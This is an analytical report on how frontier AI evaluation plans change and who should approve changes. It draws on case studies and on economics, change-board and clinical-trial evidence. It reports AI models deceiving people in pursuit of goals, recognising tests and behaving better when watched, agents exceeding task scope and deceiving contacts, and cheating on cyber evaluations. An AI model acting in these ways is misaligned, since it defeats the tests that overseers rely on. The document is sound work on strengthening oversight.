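While AISI was preparing to resume its cyber tests, OpenAI stopped some of its own. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, says OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. This was the company's second pause in a few weeks, as Axios had reported on August 18 a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour.

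OpenAI resumed under different rules. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. The company must also review a model before staff can use it outside research, and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. AISI needed an hour, but that was counted from the alert rather than from a halt order, so the two figures are not directly comparable. AISI's agents had already been active for three days when the alert came in, and a faster switch would not have shortened that time.

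OpenAI still released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, two days after the pause began (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). This is consistent with a pause limited to the most capable models. It also means a developer can be under a self-imposed halt for some models and a release deadline for others at the same time, perhaps with the same staff.

A developer's pause matters to an outside institute mainly because it can shorten the test window. The September pause covered eight full working days before October 1, or 40 percent of a 20-day window. If the findings are still due on the original date, the institute loses those days, and the developer has shortened the test without asking for a change. It is unclear whether any institute was testing an OpenAI model at the time, or whether OpenAI restored the lost days. A plan could prevent this loss by extending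 the deadline by the length of any suspension of access by the developer. The developer could still pause for safety reasons, but would gain no advantage in the test by doing so.

### Anthropic replaces a checkpoint

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a case in which the released model differed from the one an outside group had tested. Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint of Opus 4. Apollo advised against deploying that checkpoint, even inside Anthropic, because it deceived people so readily in pursuit of its goals. Anthropic shared the concern about that version and released a later one, which it judged similar to other recent models based on its own findings with similar prompts.

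In one sense, this is how outside testing ought to work. Apollo reported a serious problem, and Anthropic did not release the version that had it. Anthropic also published advice that it could have kept private. But Apollo's finding applied to a checkpoint that the public never used, and the assurance about the released model came from Anthropic itself, so readers have to trust Anthropic's choice of prompts to judge whether the problem went away. The system card does not make clear when Anthropic decided to replace the checkpoint, or whether Apollo had a say in which tests to repeat.

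With Mythos Preview, by contrast, AISI tested the newer checkpoint itself, so its readers had outside evidence on both versions. This took extra work that a tester with less than a week of access may be unable to do.

The new version looked safer in one of these cases and more dangerous in the other, so neither party can assume that an update will change the results in a convenient direction. It is not unusual for outside tests to use early versions. In November 2025, for instance, AISI reported on alignment evaluations that included a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. These evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Since both sides know from the start that the tested version may not be the final one, they could agree on a short set of tests to repeat on the release candidate and reserve a few days for them.

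### Models that suspect a test

A test of how a model behaves when it thinks it is unobserved loses much of its value if the model recognises the test. Anthropic met this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes told its testers that it thought they were testing it. Its September 2025 system card describes an additional experiment to find out how much this mattered. Researchers suppressed internal patterns that they associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved more often. This cast some doubt on good results in the ordinary tests, but the experiment could not show exactly how much to correct them.

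Anthropic could do this because it has full access to its own models' internals. An outside institute usually needs the developer's help, or at least deeper access than its plan provides. An institute that suspects a model has recognised a test is therefore likely to request two changes, an added experiment and wider access, after some results are already in.

The question was still causing disagreement a year later. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident. But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated, according to a Japanese technology site, XenoSpectrum, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training would be reassuring and test awareness would be a reason to discount the results,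 but the runs look the same either way. Unless the parties agree in the plan how to treat suspected test awareness, each can choose the explanation it prefers.

Making tests more realistic is an obvious but difficult remedy. In April 2026, AISI described placing an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, the identity of one human operator, and when some of the research there had taken place. Some kinds of realism also create risks, as when AISI opened its cyber ranges to the internet partly to make them realistic.

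Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. AISI has considered whether the agents in July believed they were in a fictional scenario, which could have made them more willing to deceive the people they contacted, but its evidence was mixed. So a plan cannot simply add a fixed penalty to the score on the assumption that a model that recognises a test is safer in the test than outside it.

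### A fault in the task instructions

When AISI's staff reviewed the 122 runs from July, they also found that a misconfigured task prompt had, in a number of runs, led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. The mistake did not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs an agent behaved the same way despite having the instructions it needed.

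AISI reported the fault mainly as a possible cause of the agents' behaviour, but it could also have distorted the scores. An agent that respected the limits of its task might have given up on a challenge that it could have solved with the right prompt, and so looked less capable than it was. If the bad prompts were more common on one range than on the other, they would also have biased AISI's intended comparison. AISI did not report in its August account how many runs were affected or how they were distributed between the ranges. It decided to check in future that tasks are correctly specified and solvable, which should prevent some of these faults, but it did not announce a rule for handling the scores when the checks miss one.

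In that situation, the institute can exclude the faulty runs, repeat them with a corrected prompt, or report the result both with and without them. Repeating them gives the best evidence but takes time, and here the halt ruled it out. Reporting both figures is quick and shows readers how much the result depends on the correction. Readers would want both because a correction can change a result substantially, as when one roughly halved METR's estimate for GPT-5.4.

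Such problems have occurred before and are not rare in AISI's own work. In the joint British and American test of December 2024, o1 had several reliability and tooling problems that other models did not, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. A week before the incident of July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Testers who know that some successes will be illegitimate can agree before the first run how to identify them and what to do with the score. They then need a change request only for unforeseen kinds of fault.

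### How far case reports go

These cases show that frontier testing plans change in several ways, including some that neither the developer nor the institute wanted. The decisions also seem to have been ad hoc. AISI stopped testing before it wrote its conditions for resuming. Anthropic chose the tests that replaced a second outside assessment of Opus 4, and the White House changed the order of testing through a request that became public only because officials talked to reporters. There is no public evidence in any of the six cases that a developer and an institute decided a written change request together. Private procedures may exist, but there is little sign of them in what either side has published.

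These cases cannot be used to estimate how often tests change, because accidents and political disputes attract more attention than routine corrections to an answer key. There are also many more tests than published accounts, and outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished tests ran as planned. Raconteur reported that AISI had evaluated 22 models when it had published only two detailed evaluations.

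These cases also cannot show that another process would have done better. A joint board might well have approved the open internet access in AISI's cyber ranges, because its members would have come from organisations that, according to AISI, regarded such access as normal. An independent monitor with no stake in the tests might have been more sceptical, or might have deferred to the specialists. To compare such arrangements, researchers would need change logs from many tests run under different procedures, including records of refused requests. No developer or institute has published a set of these logs.

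## Theory: when to reopen a plan and who should decide

Without change logs to compare, the choice between procedures has to rest partly on theory. Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which one party sets rules for another that knows more but wants something different. Their work helps to predict the errors each procedure is likely to produce, though it cannot settle how to test an AI model.

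### Commitment and flexibility

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies people deciding how much to save. They want some flexibility because they expect to learn more about their needs later, but they also have reason to limit their future choices because they expect temptation. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings.

The parties to an evaluation plan face a similar problem. If nobody can change the plan, the developer can't move a threshold that its model has just crossed, but the institute also can't correct a wrong answer key.

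*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) adds the possibility of checking. In one example, a company's headquarters sets spending limits for a division manager who knows more about the projects but wants to spend too much. Headquarters could let him choose freely if he had no such bias, or write a full plan for every circumstance if he had no private knowledge. Since he has both, the best rule when audits are cheap enough is to let him choose freely up to a limit. To spend more, he must submit to an audit, and headquarters then approves whatever amount the facts justify. Auditing every request is never the best rule, however cheap audits are. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) describes the same structure in world trade rules, which let governments set tariffs as they like below a negotiated cap but require them to prove special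 circumstances to exceed it.

In earlier work on government budgets, Halac and Yared noted that a constitution cannot spell out a policy for every shock, so the wording of the exception matters a great deal. Until 2010, Germany's budget rule allowed temporary deviations in case of a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", a phrase that could cover many ordinary recessions. The newer clause covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control, and parliament must approve both its use and a plan for reducing the accumulated deviation. In an evaluation plan, an exception for "technical problems" would resemble the older clause, and an exception for "a task that its own reference solution fails to solve" would resemble the newer one.

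The analogy has limits. Spending varies along a single scale, so a small overrun does little harm, whereas changing one line in a scoring script can reverse a test's result. The parties should therefore set the limit for free adjustments by their possible effect on the findings, not by their size. Halac and Yared also assume for most of their analysis that an audit reveals the truth perfectly, but two competent engineers can disagree about whether a task is broken.

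### A plan as a contract

Kasy and Spiess (2022), in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*, explain that a plan is useful when an analyst with private knowledge reports to a decision-maker who has different goals, as when a drug company reports to a regulator. A researcher who analyses data only for her own use doesn't need to commit in advance, because she gains nothing by misleading herself. Kasy and Spiess assume that the analyst can leave out a result but cannot lie about it, and that the decision-maker cannot tell an omitted result from an experiment that never took place.

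In one of their examples, the analyst has up to ten results to report and wants the reader to conclude that an effect exists. The reader accepts a 5 percent risk of a false conclusion. If he takes the reported results at face value, he will be wrong about half the time when there is no effect, because the analyst reports only the favorable ones. If he insists on seeing all ten before concluding anything, he will hardly ever detect a real effect, because some experiments usually fail to run. He does much better if the analyst declares beforehand which results she will have and promises to report them all, and he then treats any missing result as the worst possible outcome for her.

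In AI testing, the developer and the institute both know things that the executives and officials who read the report do not. Under a worst-case rule, if a planned test for a dangerous ability never ran, the report would treat the model as if it had shown that ability. A developer would then gain nothing by delaying access to avoid a test. But the rule would be unfair if the institute's own harness had failed, and it could tempt an institute that wanted a striking finding to let tests lapse. The parties could limit the rule to missed tests that were the developer's fault, though they might then argue about the cause.

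Kasy and Spiess also address how elaborate a plan should be. In a numerical example, when the analyst knew which results she would have, limiting her to a simple standard test reduced the chance of detecting a real effect only from 52 to 50 percent. When she was unsure which experiments would go ahead, the limit reduced it from 32 to 26 percent. This is a single example from economics, but it suggests that detailed contingency clauses are most useful for tests that may not run.

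They leave out the work of writing complicated plans, which can be considerable. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) mentions a project whose researchers registered ten more plans, 368 pages in all, for follow-up papers. It studies an approach in which the researcher reports the planned estimate and adds a second one from a method that looks better once the data are in. An institute could handle a disputed scoring rule the same way, by reporting both scores, but this helps less when a task was so broken that the planned score is meaningless.

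### Choosing a version after seeing the results

A test for a dangerous ability usually has several acceptable versions, with different tasks, token limits or scoring rules. Suppose a dangerous model has probability p of passing any one version by scoring below the danger threshold. It passes none of k independent versions with probability (1 − p)^k. If the developer may choose the version after seeing the results, the model passes the test whenever it passes at least one version, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

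With p = 0.2 and k = 3, the result is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. This dangerous model would pass about half the time with a free choice among three versions, compared with one time in five with a single version fixed in advance. Even one switch after an unwelcome result raises the probability to 36 percent. This can happen without dishonesty, since all the versions are acceptable and the developer's staff may sincerely prefer the one their model passed.

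Choosing among versions also makes a pass less informative. Suppose a safe model passes any one version 90 percent of the time. If one version is fixed in advance, a safe model is 4.5 times as likely to pass as the dangerous one. If the version can be chosen freely from three, the safe model almost always passes at least one and the dangerous model does so about half the time, so the ratio falls to about 2.

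In practice, versions of a test overlap. Two versions of a cyber test may share most of their tasks and the same harness, so a model that took over the network in one probably did so in the other, and a second version gives the developer little extra chance of a pass. If all the versions always agreed, the dangerous model's chance of passing would stay at 20 percent however many there were. The 49 percent figure is therefore too high for versions that tend to agree.

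Chance can still produce different results from identical tests. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted two copies of the same AI model to Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on anonymous answers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the margin of error, so a company that could choose to publish only the higher score would have benefited from luck alone. The researchers also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. Companies on that site choose among models rather than tests, and they want high scores, but picking the most favourable of several test results has the same effect. If an institute repeats a run, the model gets another chance to pass the test, which it wouldn't get if the institute only rescored the old logs.

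If someone picks the version before seeing any results, the dangerous model's chance of passing remains 20 percent, however many versions were available. This is the main argument for results-blind decisions, which let the parties change a plan without letting either pick the outcome. However, a developer has usually tested its model internally before the institute gets access, so it may have a good idea which version the model will pass. A plan could require anyone who requests a change to disclose what they already know about the model's performance on the affected tasks.

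### When the fault is in the results

Results-blind decisions are harder when an engineer finds a wrong answer key while investigating a surprising score, because she then knows whether correcting the key would raise or lower the score.

Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, describe the same problem in psychology. They took part in a project to repeat published experiments. The original authors could comment on the protocols before data collection, but they raised many of their concerns only after seeing the results. Some of the errors they pointed out were real, and both sides had made coding mistakes. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen still found it impossible to consider the late objections objectively, because everyone knew whether the replication had succeeded. They also warn of "biased debugging", the tendency to check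 unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones.

In their remedy, a data manager shuffles the outcomes so that the effect under study disappears, but leaves the rest of the data intact, including the answers that show whether participants understood the task. A separate analyst develops the method on the shuffled data, registers it, and only then receives the real data. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, by Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen, reports that in an experiment with 120 teams, blinding led to fewer deviations from the planned analysis than preregistration did. This is encouraging but not very surprising, since the blinded teams could first adapt their plans to most features of the data. Fewer deviations also do not prove that the conclusions were more accurate.

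The parties to an evaluation plan can apply this division by separating the proposer from the decider. The proposer may know the results but leaves them out of the change request. The decider judges only whether the fault is real and whether the correction fits it. For a wrong answer key, the decider needs just the task and the key. Faults that appear while an agent is working are harder to present without disclosing results, because a decider who reads a log of an agent taking over a network learns that it succeeded. The proposer could instead reproduce the fault with an older model whose results are already public.

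This makes the judgement fairer, but the developer's staff may still look for faults only in the runs where their model seemed dangerous. The institute can reduce this bias by applying each accepted correction to every run it affects, whether it makes the model look safer or more dangerous, and by inspecting a random sample of the runs that nobody has complained about. Limiting who sees early scores would also help. Clinical trials do this by showing interim results only to a separate committee.

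### Four ways to allocate the decision

Someone still has to be the decider. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, examined how the division of power affects the approval of new products. In their analysis, a company pays for research and always wants approval, while a regulator wants to approve only good products. They compared three arrangements:

- The company makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request. It stops its research as soon as the evidence is just good enough, so more bad products get through.
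- The regulator can keep asking for more evidence. Because it does not pay for the research, it asks for too much, and the company gives up on some good products early.
- The regulator commits to a standard at the start. It chooses a more lenient standard than it would otherwise have insisted on, which encourages the company to continue its research. Both sides do better than under open-ended demands.

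If research is free and delay does no harm, the committed regulator makes no errors. If research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, the total benefit to the company and the regulator is greater when the company has control. But the company in Henry and Ottaviani's model can only choose how long to continue its research, and everyone sees the findings. A developer with control over changes could redesign the test, so this result may not justify letting developers decide changes themselves.

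**If the developer decides**, changes can be quick and well informed, because its staff know the model best. But the developer could also dilute the test by cutting token limits, dropping hard tasks or relaxing a threshold until the model passes. The selection calculation then applies in full. The developer is more credible when a change works against its interest, so in a test for dangerous abilities, the institute could safely let it add better tools or a larger token budget without further approval, as long as this does not displace other tests.

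**If the institute decides**, it can refuse to weaken the test, but it may let the scope grow. Like the regulator that keeps asking for evidence, the institute does not bear the cost of a late launch, although the staff time it spends gives it some reason to stop. It can also pick a version of the test that a safe model happened to fail, which raises the risk of a false alarm, as extra tests do. Henry and Ottaviani's result suggests fixing the allowance for extra tests before the first run, for example at three days. The institute could then use those days without asking the developer, but would need its consent for more.

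**If both must agree**, neither can push through a change that serves only itself, but good changes also fail more often. If each side independently accepted 80 percent of sound corrections, only 64 percent would pass. Deadlock usually preserves the existing plan, so a developer that benefits from a broken task can keep it by withholding consent. Treating missing or invalid results as the worst case would make this less attractive. When a bad change suits both sides, joint consent offers little protection to the people who rely on the report, since they have no vote. For instance, both sides might agree to drop a test that the developer dislikes and that the institute has run badly and would rather not discuss.

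**If an outsider decides**, she has no launch date to meet and no future access to protect. But she knows less about the harness and may depend on interested parties to explain it, so she will make more mistakes from ignorance. She also needs time to understand each request, so by Halac and Yared's reasoning, the parties should send her only requests that could change the findings and settle minor ones themselves. Her independence also depends on who pays and reappoints her. If the developer does both, she may be as reluctant to displease it as an institute is when it wants access to the next model.

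### Assumptions that nobody has measured

Whatever the actual probabilities, choosing freely between versions after seeing the results can never reduce a dangerous model's chance of passing, and choosing without seeing them removes the advantage they would give. How much this matters in AI testing is unknown, because the probabilities of 20, 90 and 80 percent are illustrations and no published study shows how often a dangerous model would pass a reasonable test or how closely different versions agree. If versions nearly always agree, elaborate blinding would add delay for very little protection.

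Who should decide depends on more unknowns. The case for giving the institute control is stronger if developers often propose self-serving changes and a dangerous release would do far more harm than a late one, and weaker if institutes often add needless tests. Nobody has measured how often either side does this, or how accurately an outsider can judge a fault in an unfamiliar harness.

Institutes could measure the agreement between versions of a test without involving a new release. They would run several older models through a few versions they consider equally good, and count how often the results differ on which models cross the danger threshold.

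## Change boards: surveys and operating records

Engineering projects and IT departments have used change boards for decades. There is some evidence of how well they work, mostly from surveys of software teams and a regulator's review of British financial firms. These boards usually belong to one organisation and approve changes to working systems, so only some of the findings apply to a developer and a testing institute changing a test together.

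### How a board handles a request

Change control starts from an agreed description of how things stand, which engineers call the baseline. In a model test, the baseline is the signed evaluation plan. NIST's *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* (2011) describes how an organisation can change its baseline in six steps:

1. Someone writes a change request. NIST's sample form asks for the reason, the urgency, the other systems affected, the expected effect of not making the change, and a plan for undoing it.
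2. Staff check whether the change is on a list of exempt or pre-approved changes, which do not need the board.
3. For other changes, staff analyse the likely effects and try the change out.
4. The board receives the request together with these findings, and approves or refuses it.
5. After a refusal, the proposer can modify the change to reduce its risk and test it again, or a senior official can accept the risk. Otherwise the proposer abandons it.
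6. After an approval, staff make the change, confirm that they made it correctly, and record the new baseline. They keep several older versions for audits.

The last step matters in a model test too. If the parties agree to raise a token limit, someone should confirm from the logs that later runs used the new limit.

NASA classifies a change as major if it significantly affects matters such as cost, safety or compatibility with other products, and as minor if it corrects documents or processes without such effects. It also distinguishes a change from a waiver, which releases a project from a requirement but leaves the baseline unchanged. An evaluation plan could use the same distinction. If a server failure prevents the institute from completing one of ten planned runs, the parties could record a waiver for that run and leave the plan at ten.

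### Emergencies and routine changes

Most organisations let urgent changes bypass the full board. BMC, a software company, describes an emergency change as one that staff must make as soon as possible, such as a security patch. A smaller group that can act faster usually approves it, and documentation is not a priority. In a model test, the closest equivalent is an emergency halt like AISI's in July 2026. The parties should limit this route to stopping or restricting a test, because a developer close to launch could otherwise present almost any request as an emergency. They should also require a written record soon afterwards, because the people who rely on the findings were not present when the change was made.

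Routine changes can also bypass the board. *Change Management*, a guide from Metro State, an American university, calls these standard changes. They have a defined trigger, consist of well-known and proven tasks, and are authorised in advance. The university's *Change Enablement* page notes that ITIL 4, a framework for managing IT services, encourages organisations to spread approval more widely, for example through peer review or automated tests. The board's role may then be limited to giving expert advice on high-impact changes.

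Restarting a crashed run could be a standard change in a model test, as long as staff can identify the crash without seeing the score. This prevents them from restarting only the runs with unwelcome scores.

### What software teams reported

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* is the best-known evidence against change boards. DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, surveyed almost 1,000 people who worked in or with software teams. It recruited them through mailing lists and social media and asked them to pass the survey on. DORA asked about their approval process, including whether changes needed approval from an outside body, whether the team relied on peer review, and whether they understood the steps. It then compared the answers with four performance measures: how often a team released software, how long a finished change took to reach users, how quickly the team restored service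 after a failure, and what share of its changes caused a failure.

DORA found that respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be in the lowest-performing group. It found no evidence that this kind of approval was associated with fewer failed changes. Extra approvals were associated with slower, larger and less frequent releases, which were in turn linked to more failures. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be in the top group. DORA recommends that a colleague review each change and that automated tests catch errors early, which would leave boards to coordinate teams and advise on major business decisions.

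An earlier and much larger survey had similar results. The *2014 State of DevOps Report*, by the software company Puppet Labs and its partners, drew on more than 9,200 responses. It found that outside approval greatly slowed the delivery of changes and had "only a negligible effect on reducing failed changes". The two surveys are not independent, however, since Nicole Forsgren and Jez Humble worked on both.

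They drew a stronger conclusion in *Accelerate*, their 2018 book with Gene Kim. In a passage that Yates quotes in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, they call outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". Forrester's *The New Change Management* rejects the idea that this research discredits change management as such, pointing out that the surveys compare centralised with decentralised approval and do not test whether a team should have a process. In Forrester's own research, effective change management was associated with better system availability, but sending every change to a board was not.

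These are all correlations, and they could have other explanations. Organisations often add approvals after a run of failures, as DORA observes, so poor performance may be a cause of change boards as well as a result. Old, tangled software could both cause failures and make managers more cautious. Two of DORA's four measures are about speed, so any approval that takes time will tend to lower a team's rating even if it does some good.

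The finding on failed changes is more useful, because a board's main purpose is to prevent failures. The surveys could still miss a benefit, though. If organisations with riskier systems are more likely to set up boards, they would have more failures than others unless the boards prevented some. Similar failure rates would then suggest that boards help. A survey taken at one moment cannot rule this out, but given the finding, it is up to supporters of boards to show a benefit.

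### Boards that rarely refuse

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) used operating records as well as opinions in a review published in February 2021, which covered about a million technology changes that financial firms made in 2019. According to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* (2021), the regulator also examined 20,000 incidents, sent out questionnaires and held workshops. Firms made 98.4 percent of the changes without an incident. The other 1.6 percent corresponded to 13,767 incidents, which implies a total of about 860,000 changes rather than a million.

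The firms' boards had approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed. Some boards rejected no major changes in a full year, as Moyle, Traill and Tyndall (2021) report in *Implementing Technology Change*. The FCA suggested that boards might be performing a "flight control" role, coordinating changes more than checking their quality. In *FCA publishes analysis of risks and impact of new technology* (2021), the law firm Osborne Clarke describes a tendency to rubber-stamp changes and says the record raises questions about the competence of board members. Most firms had told the FCA that they were confident in their ability to assess major changes, but Osborne Clarke suspects that they overestimated it.

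The approval rate alone does not justify that conclusion. The FCA found that major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident. If 3 percent of major changes were bad enough to do so, a perfect board would approve the other 97 percent. A board that saw only 20 major changes in a year would have a 54 percent chance of receiving no bad ones. With 200, the chance would be below 1 percent, so refusing none of them would be much stronger evidence that the board was approving requests without proper scrutiny. The 3 percent is a rough guess based on changes that went ahead, and the share of bad proposals may well have been higher.

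A board can also have a high approval rate because engineers who expect difficult questions drop or improve weak proposals before the board meets, and neither would appear as a refusal. A joint board could keep the original wording of each request, any amendments, and any withdrawn requests in the change log. Readers could then tell whether the board had improved the requests or only approved them.

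Other results from the review are also hard to interpret. Emergency changes usually get a lighter review than normal ones, but according to Simmons & Simmons they were less likely to fail. The FCA was unsure why, and speculated that staff are more alert during an emergency. Major changes failed more often, but they are also more complex, so their higher failure rate does not show that boards are useless.

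Firms whose governance arrangements were more than a year old had proportionally fewer incidents from changes. This may be simply because those firms were better run, but it is a reason for caution about a board that two organisations create for a single test. If a developer and an institute expect to work together again, they should keep the same rules and, where possible, the same members from one model to the next.

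### Bias is harder to see than an outage

The software surveys and the FCA review measured whether systems broke, but they did not measure bias. When a bank installs faulty software, customers may find within hours that they cannot make payments, and staff can often restore the previous version. If a developer and an institute adopt a scoring rule that favours the model, the harness keeps running and the report looks normal. A board might therefore help against bias even if it does nothing to prevent outages, or it might prevent outages and do nothing about bias.

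DORA's alternative to boards would also work less well here. Automated tests can confirm that a corrected task has a solution, but not whether a threshold of 3 successes in 10 attempts is fairer than 5. Peer review by a colleague would catch many technical mistakes, but the colleague works for the same organisation and so has much the same interest in the result.

The software research is more relevant to the drawbacks of a board. Every approval takes time, and a board that meets weekly could delay a request by five working days, a quarter of a 20-day window. DORA also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and that using a single process for all changes leaves reviewers too little time for the risky ones. Both problems could easily arise in a model test if the board were made up of senior managers and had to review every missing file.

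### What a board can add

One argument for a board is the separation of duties, the principle that the person who makes a change should not also approve it. DORA accepts this principle, which is common in financial and government regulation, but says that review by a teammate can satisfy it. But when two organisations with different interests share a test, someone from the other organisation has to approve the change.

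A joint board also combines knowledge that neither side has alone, which is useful even if the board never refuses a change. The institute knows how its tasks and harness work, while the developer knows how its model behaves with different tools and prompts and may recognise that a low score comes from a badly configured tool. Forrester found that organisations adopting faster, more flexible methods still regarded their change process as essential for coordination.

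Finally, a board makes the decision visible, because named people have to approve the change, date their approval and give their reasons. An executive or official who later doubts the result then knows whom to ask. Without a board, engineers from the two sides may settle a change by phone, and nobody else will know that they had a choice.

At least one pair of AI companies has shared a safety board. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release, and used the process for GPT-4. The board reviews releases rather than changes to an outside institute's tests, and both companies have a commercial interest in the models.

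Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an investigation by The New Yorker, according to which Microsoft bypassed the joint board and tested GPT-4 on users in India through Bing in 2022, against OpenAI's advice. If this account is correct, the agreement could not stop the company that controlled the product. Either side could also bypass the board in a model test, since the institute runs the harness and the developer controls the checkpoint and the access. The plan should therefore require the final report to list any change that either side made without the board's approval, along with the results it affected.

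### Rules for a joint board

In its sample board charter, NIST advises keeping the board as small as possible while representing the critical perspectives. For a model test, two members from each side would probably be enough. One should be an engineer who understands the tasks or the model, and the other should have the authority to commit their organisation, as NASA requires of its board members. Otherwise the board will have to wait for approval from people who are not on it. The developer should not appoint anyone responsible for the launch date.

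The charter also has to specify whether the chair can overrule the other members. This can make sense within a company, because the chair answers for the whole project. At NASA, the board's chair is someone with authority over changes to the project. On a joint board, a chair with a casting vote would give one side control, so the chair should only run the meetings.

A quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid decision) should include at least one person from each side and at least one engineer. This prevents one side from deciding alone, but it also lets either side block a request by staying away, so each member should have a named deputy. If a side still sends nobody, the request should count as undecided, and the plan's default outcome should apply once the time limit passes.

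Most decisions do not need a meeting. Members can receive the request in writing, reply by a fixed time with a vote and a reason, and meet only if someone objects or asks for a discussion. It is better if they reply before seeing each other's answers, so that a junior engineer does not just follow a senior colleague. The reasons in the written replies can go straight into the change log, so no one needs to take minutes.

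Deadlock is harder to resolve than in a company, where a board can refer a dispute to a manager above both sides. A developer and an independent institute have no such manager. They could agree in advance on a different answer for each kind of dispute:

- If they disagree about whether a task is broken, an outside engineer whom both sides named before the test examines the task.
- If they disagree about scoring, the institute reports the planned score first and the alternative beside it.
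- If the developer refuses wider access, the refusal stands, but the report says what the institute asked for and why.

The hardest rule to write is the one for members who have seen results, because the few people at an institute who understand the harness are probably also running the tests. NIST's charter mentions the possibility of inviting the proposer as a guest. This would help because an engineer who knows the results could explain the fault, answer questions and leave before the vote.

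Before each decision, members should declare which relevant results they have seen, including results from the developer's internal tests. Any member who has seen relevant results should pass their vote to a deputy who has not. If everyone on one side has seen such results, the board can still decide, but it should record that the decision was not results-blind. It should not show the results to everyone for the sake of fairness, because then no member could judge the request without knowing them.

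### Which changes justify a board

Even a small board takes up the time of people who are busy with the test, so the parties should use it for changes that could alter the findings or that depend on both sides. In a test of a few weeks, the work could be divided like this:

| Change | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting a crashed run or restoring a missing file | The institute, which logs it | The fault is visible without the score, and waiting wastes test time |
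| Correcting an answer key or a faulty task | One engineer from each side; the board if they disagree | Two specialists can usually check the fault directly |
| Adding a test | The institute, within an agreed allowance of days; the board beyond it | Further tests need the developer's time and access |
| Dropping or replacing a planned test | The board | Evidence may disappear from the report |
| Changing a scoring rule or threshold | The board before any results; afterwards it may only add a second score | The change could reverse the conclusion |
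| Reducing access or moving the deadline | The board | Weaker testing can make the model look safer |
| Supplying a new checkpoint | The board | Both sides must settle which results still hold and which tests to repeat |
| Halting a dangerous test | Either side, at once; the board reviews it later | A delay could harm outsiders |

A board is most useful for a new checkpoint. The developer knows what it changed in the model, the institute knows which tests are sensitive to those changes, and deciding which tests to repeat takes judgement that a fixed rule may not capture. A board is also useful when access is reduced or deadlines change, because both sides have to rearrange their work.

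Joint consent offers little protection when both sides want to drop a test, so the final report should name every dropped test and give the board's reason. A board is also a poor judge of a threshold once it knows the results, because its members would in effect be voting on whether the model passed.

If the whole test lasts less than a week, even these cases leave little time for a board. Two named people, one from each side, could instead answer requests the same day, under the same rules about authority, reasons and results already seen. Each decision would draw on less expertise, but neither side could change the test alone.

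## Independent monitors: clinical trial practice and early AI pilots

An independent monitor works for neither the developer nor the testing institute, unlike the members of a joint change board, who each work for one of them. Medicine has used independent monitors for decades. Many clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who review the results as they accumulate and advise the sponsor (the company or public body responsible for the trial) whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Nobody has yet publicly used such a monitor to approve changes to an AI evaluation plan. But in 2026 two developers let outside evaluators work in their offices, which gives some idea of the time and access a monitor would need.

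### How a data monitoring committee works

In 1967, an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal committees to monitor large trials. Someone had to review the accumulating results to protect patients, but people closely involved in a trial might not judge those results objectively. Drug companies began using these committees more often in the 1990s. US rules require them only for certain emergency research conducted without every patient's consent, though some public funders also require them.

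The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, has published guidance for sponsors. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) is the final version. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is meant to replace it, but the FDA still listed that document as a draft in July 2026. Both consist mainly of recommendations, and they describe much the same arrangement:

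- A written charter sets out the committee's purpose, its meeting schedule, and who may see which data. Ideally, the sponsor and the members agree on it before the first patient enrols.
- The sponsor usually appoints the members, who are mostly doctors in the relevant field with at least one statistician. A committee can have as few as three people.
- Members should have no continuing financial tie to the sponsor apart from their fee. The FDA also advises against choosing people with strong views on the treatment, or doctors who are enrolling patients in the trial.
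- Meetings have an open and a closed session. The sponsor can attend the open one, which deals with matters such as slow recruitment and missing data. In the closed session, the members examine the results for each treatment group.
- A separate statistician prepares those results and presents them, but has no vote. The FDA prefers someone from outside the sponsor who takes no part in decisions about the trial's design, because a person who knows the results can give them away by a facial expression.
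- The committee makes recommendations and the sponsor decides. Usually the recommendation is to continue as planned, and the committee's report can be a single sentence.

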